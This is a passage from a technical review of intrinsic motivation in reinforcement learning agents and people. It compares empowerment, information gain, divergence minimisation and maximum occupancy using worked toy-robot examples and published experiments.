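3. *Selection.* The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, or chooses at random in a way that favours better sequences.

Expected free energy appears only in the second operation, where Biehl and colleagues show that empowerment, predictive information or information gain can replace it. Some versions of expected free energy include a term for the same information gain that Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent maximises.

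Empowerment requires a longer forecast than the other intrinsic motivations because, to evaluate its next few actions, the agent has to find the distribution over later actions that would give it the most influence. The framework therefore allows for potential empowerment.

The result is a common notation, since the framework places very few limits on what a motivation can be. Biehl and colleagues require only that a motivation depend on the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions, and they call this condition necessary but not sufficient. A function that scored each plan by the probability of seeing a red image would also meet it. Their more important result is that if the same beliefs can serve any of these motives, a theory of perception cannot establish which motive an agent has.

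### Where the curiosity comes from

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) investigates where the information-gain term comes from by comparing two ways of pursuing the same preferences $P$ over observations. An *evidence objective* maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 P(o)]$, which is ordinary reward maximisation with $\log_2 P(o)$ as the reward. A *divergence objective* minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $Q$ is the distribution of observations the agent expects from its plan.

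Suppose the robot's preferences give image A a 90 per cent probability and image B 10 per cent. Under the evidence objective, always producing A scores $-0.15$ bits and a 90–10 mixture scores $-0.47$ bits, so the robot always produces A. Under the divergence objective, the robot produces the mixture, because its divergence is 0, compared with 0.15 bits for always producing A.

The divergence objective favours variety because

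$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(o)\right]-H(O),\qquad H(O)=I(S;O)+H(O\mid S).$$

An agent that minimises the divergence therefore tries to keep the entropy of its observations high, and information gain is part of that entropy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that matching a distribution produces information-seeking and that maximising reward does not. Many reward-maximising methods add a bonus for random actions, which makes the agent explore but doesn't direct it to what it doesn't know.

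However, the other part of the entropy, $H(O\mid S)$, is noise, and the divergence objective rewards it just as much. The table gives the value of each objective in bits (lower is better) for a robot that has no preference among the four images and looks one step ahead.

| Room | Evidence cost | Divergence | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clock | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switchboard, with a particular button planned | 2 | 2 | 2 |
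| Sealed box, before looking | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that minimised the divergence would have no preference between the random screen and the box. Expected free energy separates them because it equals the divergence plus $H(O\mid S)$, which penalises noise. (Millidge and colleagues state that expected free energy is an upper bound on the divergence only when information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. Their equation implies instead that information gain must not exceed that entropy, which is always true if beliefs are accurate and the number of possible observations is finite.) When the robot has nothing left to learn and its observations are predictable, expected free energy equals the evidence cost.

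Even the penalty for noise depends on what the designer treats as hidden. In the table, $S$ is a lasting fact, such as which image the box contains. If the designer leaves the building unchanged but defines $S$ as the image the screen is about to show, watching the screen removes 2 bits of uncertainty about $S$. The expected free energy of watching it then falls from 2 to 0, and the robot has as much reason to watch the screen as to open the box.

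Millidge and colleagues also use the divergence objective to explain probability matching. When one option pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. A divergence objective predicts this if their target is a 90–10 split between the options, but not if their target concerns winning. Someone who aims to win 95 per cent of the time, for example, comes closest by always choosing the better option.

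### One divergence for perception and action

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues, 2020) covers more drives than any other proposal. It treats everything the agent senses as an input $x$ and everything else about the agent, such as its beliefs, actions and skills, as a hidden variable $z$. The actual distribution $p(x,z)$ depends partly on the world and partly on the agent. The designer supplies a target distribution $\tau(x,z)$, which serves as both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. The agent adjusts whatever it can to minimise the joint divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z))$.

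Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$ and $\tau(x,z)$ as $\tau(x)\,\tau(z\mid x)$ splits the joint divergence in two:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid z)\,\|\,\tau(x)\big)\right]}_{\text{preference term}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\tau(z\mid x)-\log_2 p(z)\right]}_{\text{information term}}.$$

The preference term measures how far the inputs are from the preferred ones. The information term is a lower bound on $I(X;Z)$. If $z$ is a skill and $\tau(z\mid x)$ is a classifier that guesses the skill, it is the average skill reward. Other choices of $z$ give other drives:

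| Hidden variable | Target | What the agent gains from future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Factorised | Action entropy only |
| Actions | Links actions to inputs | Effective empowerment |
| Skills | Links skills to inputs | Skill reward |
| Model parameters | Links parameters to inputs | Information gain about how the world works |
| Hidden states | Links states to inputs | Information gain about the current situation |

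A factorised target here combines the world's dynamics with a fixed preference over actions and doesn't otherwise link actions to inputs. The dynamics appear in both $p$ and $\tau$, so they cancel. If the preference over actions is uniform and there is no external reward, minimising what remains means maximising the entropy of the actions. The robot presses its buttons at random and scores 2 bits a step, even at the clock, where the buttons do nothing.

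An agent has to infer only some hidden variables from past inputs. It already knows which actions and skills it has used, but it never observes its model's parameters directly, so it has to infer them from past inputs and can seek future inputs that would reveal more. Hafner and colleagues conclude that learning and exploration belong to the same objective, and that any agent that learns a representation of its world should also have an information-gain reward for improving it.

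The table's empowerment term is effective empowerment, because $p(x,z)$ describes what the agent actually does. Hafner and colleagues also mention potential empowerment but do not derive it.

The derivation of effective empowerment has another limitation, which becomes clear when one adds the two terms back together. Let $z$ be the button the robot presses and $x$ the next image. As in Hafner and colleagues' derivation, the target gives every image the same probability, and the agent learns to guess the button from the image. The divergence is a cost, in bits:

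| What the robot does | Preference term | Information term | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses random buttons at the switchboard | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Presses one button at the switchboard | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Presses random buttons at the clock | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Presses random buttons at the screen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can influence the image only at the switchboard, but it does equally well at the screen, where noise produces the variety. This follows from an identity from Millidge and colleagues, in which the joint divergence equals the divergence between $p(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ plus a penalty for guessing $z$ badly. Once the robot guesses $z$ as well as possible, only the divergence between $p(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ is left, and it does not depend on how much the robot influences its inputs. An objective can therefore contain an empowerment term without producing an agent that seeks empowerment.

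### Could the same form describe anything?

Any explanation the framework gives might come entirely from the choice of $z$ and the target $\tau$. Hafner and colleagues grant that a KL objective can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern, because the pattern itself can serve as the target. A robot that spins on the spot forever minimises its divergence from a target of spinning, just as a robot that explores a building minimises its divergence from a target of exploring. Unless the choice of target is restricted, the framework fits both robots and doesn't explain why either behaves as it does.

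One reply is to limit which models can serve as targets. Hafner and colleagues suggest that intelligent agents may use especially expressive models, meaning models flexible enough to fit many kinds of experience, and they propose testing this on artificial agents and animals. The framework also specifies how drives combine. If $z$ includes both skills and model parameters, a single mutual information term covers both, so a bit about a skill counts as much as a bit about the world. A designer who instead adds separate bonuses for skills and curiosity has to choose their weights, and an experiment could show that equal weights work badly.

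A shared form can also suggest objectives that nobody has tried. Hafner and colleagues propose measuring empowerment over all future inputs instead of the input a fixed number of steps ahead. They also propose looking for places where many skills would work. Millidge and colleagues derive a motive to find out what one's earlier actions did. In their example, a rat has pulled a lever that unlocks one of two doors, and this motive leads it to check which one. As a precedent, they cite researchers who obtained better algorithms by rewriting ordinary reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference.

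These replies show that the framework can help researchers invent objectives, but they provide little evidence that it explains the drives. Hafner and colleagues' paper has no experiments, and most of the objectives it derives were already known. Its suggestion of replacing KL divergence with another measure resembles METRA's later use of the Wasserstein distance, but that distance may not be why METRA worked. A stronger test would fix the class of targets before anyone observed the agent's behaviour.

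### Entropy with and without constraints

Kiefer proposes a simpler common principle, that intrinsic drives maximise entropy subject to a constraint. Empowerment fits because $I(A;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A)$, so the agent seeks varied observations on the condition that its actions determine them. Active inference fits because the agent keeps its beliefs as uncertain as its model and the evidence allow. But for any behaviour, one can choose a constraint that only that behaviour meets, and under that constraint it has the highest possible entropy. The principle can therefore fit any behaviour, just as a free choice of target can.

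A rival proposal seems to do without a constraint. Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, introduce the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to act and move in as many different ways as it can over its future. It maximises

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right],$$

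where $\alpha$ is the weight on varied actions and $\beta$ the weight on unpredictable results. This reverses a common explanation of exploration. Animals don't explore in order to find food, on this view, but eat in order to go on exploring.

Survival follows because a dead agent has only one available action. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and a robot with four actions has enough battery for five more steps. A charger three steps away would keep it running indefinitely. If the robot acts at random until the battery dies, it collects 2 bits per step, worth 8.2 bits after discounting. If it walks straight to the charger, it collects nothing on the way but can then act at random indefinitely, which is worth $0.9^3\times 20=14.6$ bits. The robot therefore goes to the charger, even though charging itself is not rewarded.

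This comes closer than the other proposals to the strongest kind of unification, because one objective with fixed settings produces both varied behaviour and self-preservation. But it doesn't produce every drive. The next table shows the score per step, with $\alpha=1$, for a robot that presses buttons at random and knows how each room works.

| Room | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=-1$ | Empowerment |
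|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Switchboard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With $\beta=0$, the robot has no reason to prefer buttons that work, and with $\beta=1$, it prefers the noisy screen. A negative $\beta$ penalises noise, and Kiefer describes the resulting objective as an approximation to empowerment. However, this objective still gives the robot 2 bits for pressing the useless buttons at the clock.

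Kiefer's attempt to connect empowerment to active inference has the same difficulty. Kiefer writes the mutual information between a plan $\pi$ and the final observation as $H(\pi)-H(O\mid\pi)$. The correct expression is $H(O)-H(O\mid\pi)$, and the two agree only when plans and observations have equal entropy. At the clock, Kiefer's expression gives 2 bits and the correct one gives 0. Kiefer also cites a result of Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. That result uses a version of free energy that rewards the entropy of plans. Under Kiefer's formula for this free energy, a robot with equal preferences for all the images would score the same at the clock and the switchboard.

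Kiefer's main objection to maximum occupancy is that an agent that maximized only entropy should find death attractive. In the simulations a dead agent stays in one state forever, so its entropy is zero, but a real body decays, which raises the entropy of the whole system. Kiefer concludes that the principle relies on a hidden constraint, a boundary between the agent, which has actions, and its environment. The objection is strongest when $\beta$ is positive, because with $\beta=0$ the entropy of a decaying body doesn't count. Maximum occupancy does assume a boundary between agent and environment, but so does empowerment, which also has to distinguish an agent's actions from everything else.

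The choice of actions matters in a similar way. Adding useless buttons to a room would raise the robot's score under maximum occupancy but would not change its empowerment.

Experiments have not settled the matter. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that their agents behave in more varied ways than agents driven by empowerment or expected free energy. Kiefer replies that the agents could observe the full state of the world, so active inference agents had no hidden states to investigate, and that the default setting was $\beta=0$. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) has since extended maximum occupancy to agents that have to infer hidden states. These agents switched between seeking food and exploring different food sources, depending on their energy and beliefs. Mylonas describes the principle as having no epistemic targets, so it doesn't reward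 knowledge itself. Any curiosity has to come from what the knowledge allows the agent to do.

### Sensitivity to one's own actions

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin and colleagues unify a narrower group of objectives, and their settings are just three numbers. The agent acts for $T_a$ steps, waits for $\Delta T$ steps, and then observes the world until step $T_e$. Generalised empowerment is the capacity from the actions to the states it observes:

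$$\max_{p(a)} I\big(A_0,\dots,A_{T_a-1};\;X_{T_a+\Delta T},\dots,X_{T_e}\mid x_0\big).$$

- If the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state, this is the original empowerment.
- If it acts once, waits, and observes only the final state, the result is closely related to a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a small disturbance grows. Here only disturbances that the agent can cause count.
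- If it acts once and observes everything that follows, the result is a version of causal entropic forcing, a 2013 proposal by Wissner-Gross and Freer in which a system moves so as to maximise the entropy of its possible future paths.

Tiomkin and colleagues assume weak actions and Gaussian noise. Each independent way of pushing the system then contributes $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho\sigma)$ bits, where $\sigma$ is the power the agent puts into the push and $\rho$ measures how strongly the system responds. Martius and colleagues' score for a single joint, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+L^2)$, has the same form, with $L$ as the joint's sensitivity. Both scores are higher where small changes have large effects.

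This helps to explain why empowerment balances poles. Gravity amplifies the movement from a slight push to an upright pendulum, but pulls a hanging pendulum back. After half a second, the same push moves a one-metre pendulum about 2.3 times as far if it starts upright than if it starts hanging. An agent with a weak motor therefore has more influence at the top.

All three versions of generalised empowerment swung a simulated pendulum upright and kept it there, with a time horizon of only half a second. The pendulum reached the top in about 13 seconds with the original version and about 10 with the other two. The original version also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart.

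This is good evidence for a family of objectives, since changing a few numbers turns one member into another and all of them work on the same task. But they all measure influence. The agents knew the equations of motion beforehand, so they had nothing to be curious about. Tiomkin and colleagues also had to change causal entropic forcing to fit it into the family. The original counts all the variety in the future, but their version counts only the variety that the agent's first action can cause.

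### Influencing and being open to influence

As Abel et al. define it, plasticity is empowerment with the direction of influence reversed. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces their measure of empowerment to Capdepuy, who replaced Klyubin and colleagues' fixed action sequences with a feedback loop. Because only the direction differs, Abel et al. can prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

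They also prove a conservation law for directed information, which implies the tension between plasticity and empowerment. The simplest form of the law is that the information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing back add up to the total mutual information between the two. This total cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so a robot with four buttons has at most 2 bits per step to divide between the two directions. If it presses random buttons at the switchboard, all 2 bits flow from the robot to the world. If it presses a different button for each image on the random screen, all 2 bits flow from the world to the robot. If it alternates between the two rooms, it averages about 1 bit in each direction.

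No objective can therefore maximize both quantities at once. Abel et al. suggest that designers need to consider both, and speculate that a system is best thought of as an agent only if it has some of each. The robot at the switchboard, which ignores every image it sees, would fully satisfy an objective that rewarded only effective empowerment.

Learning limits the robot's influence on the world less than constant responsiveness does. Suppose the robot doesn't know how the switchboard is wired and wants one particular image. It tries the buttons in a fixed order until the image appears, then keeps pressing the button that worked. Its observations affect only when it stops searching, which amounts to 2 bits of plasticity however long it continues. The limit over 100 steps is 200 bits, so the robot could learn what it needs and still have nearly all of that capacity left for influencing the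 world.

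## Whether the drives come apart in people and artificial agents

A robot's designer knows the robot's objective, but researchers have to infer a child's objective from how the child plays. Several experiments now measure curiosity, control and variety in the same people or agents. If a single drive explains exploration, one measure should predict people's choices and the others should add nothing. If there are several drives, each measure should improve the prediction even after accounting for the others. The drives may also operate in sequence, with people satisfying their curiosity first and seeking control once they know enough to exercise it.

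### Learning causes and gaining control

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* that learning what causes what and gaining empowerment are two sides of one process. Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, give the full argument in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). They start from the interventionist account of causation, under which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Empowerment also depends on interventions that reliably change outcomes. They conclude that learning an accurate causal model necessarily makes an agent more empowered, and that gaining empowerment makes its causal model more accurate.

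The proposal might also explain how young children can learn causes. Nobody can compare every possible causal model with the evidence, but a child can look for actions that have an effect. In experiments from the 1970s that Yiu and colleagues describe, a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile, and babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched what happened. In another study, babies smiled and cooed when their own movements produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred independently of them. Babies in a 2023 experiment alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to watch but a better test of their control. Alternating was also a good way to find out how the mobile worked, so curiosity would explain it too.

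Taken literally, the equivalence fails in both directions. A robot that discovers that its buttons have no effect on the clock improves its causal model but gains no empowerment. A robot that walks from the corner of the 5×5 grid to the centre gains 1.12 bits of two-step empowerment, but learns nothing if it already knew the map. Yiu and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that researchers usually treat empowerment as a feature of the states an agent moves to, while work on causal learning concerns the agent's internal model, and that a formal bridge between the two would be very desirable. The proposal is most plausible for the empowerment an agent gains by learning, as the robot did when it worked out the switchboard's wiring.

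Yiu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, who watched three machines, each with three slots, that turned one star into another. On the first machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. On the second, every slot produced the same star, and on the third, the star's size was random. The choice of slot conveys 1.58 bits about the star on the first machine and 0 bits on the other two, although Yiu and colleagues call the second machine "purely controllable".

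When the experimenters added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults chose that slot on the first machine. This shows that many of them had learned how the machine worked, but not that they valued control for its own sake, since anyone who has to make an extra-small star needs a machine that makes one on request.

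A later question came closer to motivation. Asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults chose the first. Asked which they would keep to play with, only 31 per cent and 59 per cent did. The random machine's share rose from 20 to 35 per cent among children and from about 7 to 20 per cent among adults. (Some of these shares follow from the reported test statistics. The paper prints 66.7 per cent for adults who chose the random machine for work, which must be a misprint, because 75 per cent chose another machine.)

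Someone with a fixed preference for empowerment would choose the same way whether the experimenter said "work" or "play". The shift in choices between the two fits separate preferences for control and variety whose weights depend on the setting. It also fits ordinary practical reasoning, because a machine that makes things on request is better for work. The children's choices for play were close to an even three-way split, which is what guessing would produce.

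In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine's stars varied in both size and brightness, but the slots controlled only one of the two. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled size. Children can therefore pick out the feature they control while another varies at random, at least when they are told which feature matters.

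### Separate weights for control and curiosity

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. The game has no score, which gives players more freedom to choose what they want. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine objects in pairs to create up to 720 objects. Brändle and colleagues defined an object's empowerment as the number of further objects it leads to, which is 83 for a human and only one for an alien. Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the study used neural networks trained on word meanings and parts of the game's rules to approximate their guesses.

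In the model that best described the players, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, and a preference for objects the player had rarely used, a simple form of curiosity, had a weight of 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing after creating empowering objects, and less likely after combinations that merely worked. These results favour several drives with separate weights. The evidence for curiosity is weaker because the analysis could not fully distinguish a preference for rarely used objects from random choice.

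The weight on empowerment also needs some care. A combination that produces nothing has no empowerment, so a player who only wants combinations to work will appear to seek empowerment as well. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared each chosen combination with an alternative that matched it in success or failure. The weight on empowerment was then only 0.08, although still clearly above zero. (This test used the game's real rules instead of the estimated guesses, so the two weights are not directly comparable.)

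Brändle and colleagues also paid people to play two smaller versions with identical rules. For the 97 people who saw meaningful names and pictures, the weights were 0.30 for empowerment and 0.09 for rarely used objects. For another 98 people, who saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures, the weights were −0.05 and 0.09. The result shows that empowerment can guide exploration only when people already know something about their options. It doesn't show that the second group had lost interest in control, because people can hardly aim for useful objects when they have no idea which ones are useful.

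In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik put entropy (how evenly people spread their exploration), information gain and empowerment into one model of choice. In the first experiment, about 40 adults combined objects in a pot for up to ten minutes to discover a hidden rule. In the second, another 40 built objects and tested them on a detector that responded 80 per cent of the time to the right features and 20 per cent otherwise. The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation in each measure multiplied the odds of a choice and the odds of a correct answer about the causes afterwards.

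| Measure | Choice, pot | Correct answer, pot | Choice, detector | Correct answer, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| Information gain | 1.12 | no reliable effect | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Entropy | 1.10 | no reliable effect | 0.87 | no reliable effect |

Information gain still helped predict both sets of choices when the model included empowerment, which suggests that gaining empowerment and learning causes are not the same thing. The measures were only weakly correlated, between −0.28 and 0.42 in the first experiment and between −0.02 and 0.12 in the second. But people especially favoured options that scored highly on both empowerment and information gain, so the two seem to work together, as Gopnik's proposal would suggest. People whose exploration had higher empowerment also learned more about the causes, which fits the proposal. The influence could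 run the other way, though, since someone who works out the rule early can then exert more control.

Separate weights don't prove separate drives. Dai and Gopnik told participants to discover the rule and paid a bonus for performance. A person who cared only about the bonus would have good reason to choose informative tests and controllable ones, and so would get a positive weight on both. The definition of information gain also changed between the experiments, from a count of new combinations to a reduction in uncertainty about the causes, so comparing its weights across the two experiments means little.

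In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) offer one version of the missing formal link. They define representational empowerment as the channel capacity between the changes an agent could make to its own model and the models that could result. In practice, they measure the resulting models by the goals the agent can achieve with them. Seventy people investigated flasks linked by hidden causal rules. At each step, they chose which property of a flask to change and whether to observe the result in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations were noisier. They chose medium detail 43 per cent of the time, fine 38 per cent and coarse 19 per cent.

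Representational empowerment best predicted how closely people looked, and ordinary empowerment best predicted what they changed. Each outperformed information gain on its part of the task, which favours two objectives of the same form over a mixture of empowerment and curiosity. In matching simulations, agents that used each kind of empowerment for its own part recovered the causal links in new tasks with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for agents that used information gain for both parts and 0.37 for random agents. Agents that used ordinary empowerment for both parts scored 0.12. They always chose the finest observations, because more distinguishable readings look like more control even when the extra detail is noise.

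The comparison somewhat favours representational empowerment, because Dai and colleagues calculate it from the agent's ability to achieve goals and then give people goals of that kind. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about what people do without a task.

### Does curiosity come first?

The scrambled game suggests one reason the drives might act in sequence. People who know nothing about their options can be curious about them but can't yet tell which give them control. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied how the measures change over time. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to aim for. They also trained artificial agents for a million steps, each with a reward for entropy, a reward based on information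 gain, or an external reward for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements.

People who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not consistently higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

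The curves could have these shapes even if people's motives never changed. Lidayan and colleagues calculate entropy from how often a player has been in each state, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of states. They calculate empowerment separately for every state, using the results the player has seen there, and add up the values. Suppose a player finds new states at a constant rate and visits them all equally often, and each state contributes 1 bit of empowerment:

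| States found | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 40 |
| 80 | 6.32 | 80 |

The first ten states raise entropy by 3.32 bits and the last forty raise it by only 1 bit, while empowerment rises by the same amount with each state. This player might be exploring out of curiosity throughout, or choosing moves at random. To show that a player's motive changes, one would have to find that the same player gives control more weight later in the game when offered the same kind of choice.

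The example also shows why a correlation between measures doesn't establish a common drive. Players who find more states score higher on both measures, whatever their reason for exploring. Skill, persistence and earlier experience could all help players find more states, and 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft before.

How much entropy or empowerment an agent achieves is a poor guide to what it was trying to achieve. The artificial agents show this more directly, because their rewards are known. The agent with the external reward had about as much entropy and empowerment as the agent rewarded for information gain, and more empowerment than the children, although its reward included neither measure. The agent that Lidayan and colleagues rewarded for entropy had less of it than the other trained agents.

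People may also explore by setting themselves goals. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who mentioned goals more often tended to unlock more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues consider this result preliminary because the sample was small.

### A task that separates the predictions

Different drives often lead to the same action. A robot rewarded for learning how a switchboard is wired and a robot rewarded for controlling it will both try new buttons. To tell the drives apart, an experiment needs a place that an agent with one drive would seek out and an agent with the other would not.

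Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built such a place into a maze of images. Participants chose among three buttons at each image and had to reach a reward five times. In a side area of 50 images, one button always led back to the main path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. As with the random screen, someone seeking information should eventually lose interest, while someone seeking surprise or novelty (here, images they have rarely seen) may keep returning.

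Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed data from 57 participants, who knew that there were three rewards, of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, although each could find only one. Those who had found the 2-franc reward kept exploring the side area, and there was no sign that their searches became shorter over the last four rounds. Some who had found the 4-franc reward also kept exploring it, although there was no better reward to find. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the entire route to the reward, so participants were not simply lost.

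A model with novelty as its intrinsic reward described participants' choices best, followed by one with information gain. Each model combined its intrinsic reward with the monetary reward, and the weights depended on how much more a participant could hope to win. By the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60 per cent of individual choices correctly, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

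Modirshanechi and colleagues did not fit an empowerment model, but one can calculate what one-step empowerment would favour. In the side area, a person can only return to the path or make another random jump, so empowerment is 1 bit. On the main path, the three buttons usually lead to three different known results, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. One-step empowerment therefore favours the main path and can't explain why people kept going to the side area. This is the clearest case against a single drive for control, although people were searching for money and the winning model had about 30 adjustable parameters.

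### Agents with one drive or two

Researchers can give artificial agents different drives and compare their effects. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) added either a curiosity reward or an empowerment-inspired reward to a rare external one, and neither was better overall. With three connected rooms, the curious agent mastered the task in about 330,000 steps, the empowerment-inspired agent in 670,000, and an agent without an intrinsic reward in 6.7 million. When the agent had to fetch a key from behind one door to open another, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest, taking 210,000 steps compared with 280,000 for the curious agent.

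Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, combined information gain and empowerment in one agent, either by adding or multiplying them. The example of the building with the switchboard shows how much this choice matters. The scores are in bits and apply to the robot's next step. Information gain is scored for trying something new where the robot can.

| Situation | Information gain | Empowerment | Sum | Product |
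|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed box, before looking | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Switchboard, wiring unknown | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Switchboard, one button known | 1.58 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| Switchboard, all buttons known | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sum rewards a situation even if it satisfies only one drive. The product rewards only situations in which the robot already has some control and still has something to learn, so it gives the robot no reason to press the first button. But unlike the product, the sum needs a weight for each drive, because measuring one drive in smaller units would change which situation the robot prefers.

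Mantiuk and colleagues tested information and empowerment rewards in a small grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent that sought only information discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while studying the ice. The one that sought only empowerment stayed where it started and survived. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had recognised it, and made more discoveries per death than either of the others.

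Mantiuk and colleagues also tested agents that learned their own representation of the world from images. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for new tasks in predictable grids, while empowerment prepared them better in random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part. The information-seeking agent fixated on walls that moved at random, which Mantiuk and colleagues take as evidence that, in practice, information gain doesn't separate noise from what the agent has yet to learn. But the reward measured changes in the agent's estimate of the current state, rather than what it learned about the rules, and a randomly moving wall keeps changing that estimate.

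Mantiuk and colleagues argue that development isn't a simple sequence from curiosity to control, because competence also makes more curiosity possible. A child who learns to walk, for example, can reach new places to be curious about. Their simulations support the idea that the drives complement each other, but don't test the order in which the drives develop, because each agent kept the same reward throughout its intrinsic training. The researchers leave changing the reward weights over time to future work.

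Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They trained the same kind of agent on 24 intrinsic rewards and tested how useful its model of the world was for later tasks. They sorted the rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency, which includes both empowerment and skill rewards. Curiosity did best overall in 25 simulated movement tasks and in Craftax, a faster version of Crafter. In Craftax, the best agent reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task itself, while many of the entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration.

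This is compatible with Lidayan and colleagues' finding that information gain poorly predicted people's success in nearly the same game. Their measure counts untried actions, and most actions in Crafter do nothing, so a player can score highly by trying useless ones. Keller and colleagues' best curiosity rewards use other formulas, such as prediction error. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency rewards did badly in Craftax because mutual information is hard to estimate from images. If so, the ranking partly reflects how well current methods can compute each reward, and a better estimator could change it.

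## Using these rewards alongside an external task

Most designers want an agent to do a particular task, and they use intrinsic rewards to help it learn. They usually add a multiple of the intrinsic reward to the external one, as Massari and colleagues did in their tasks with connected rooms and keys. This can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In other cases the task doesn't exist yet, and the designer hopes that an agent with plenty of control will do well at whatever task comes later. Mathematical results now show limits to both uses.

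### When a bonus outweighs the task

Suppose a robot is one step away from a charger. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. At every step the robot also earns a bonus of $\beta$ times the empowerment of the cell it ends up in, and its present cell has 3.70 bits, like the centre of the 5×5 grid. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays where it is forever collects

$$3.70\beta\,(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=\frac{3.70\beta}{1-0.9}=37\beta.$$

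The robot prefers this to the charger if $37\beta > 1$, or $\beta$ is above about 0.027. At that weight the bonus is only 0.1 per step, a tenth of the task reward, so a designer who compared the two step by step might think it harmless. The threshold is lower for more patient agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth $370\beta$, and the threshold falls to about 0.0027.

A reward that runs out interferes less with the external task. Suppose the robot could first look into the sealed box, receive $2\beta$ for 2 bits of information gain, step back and then go to the charger. The detour delays the charger's reward by two steps, so the total return is $2\beta+0.81$. This is higher than the return from going straight to the charger if $\beta$ exceeds 0.095, but after the detour the robot has nothing more to learn from the box and goes to the charger. If it remembers the image, it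 won't make the detour on later runs.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes the best policy. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, but pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a whole run, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

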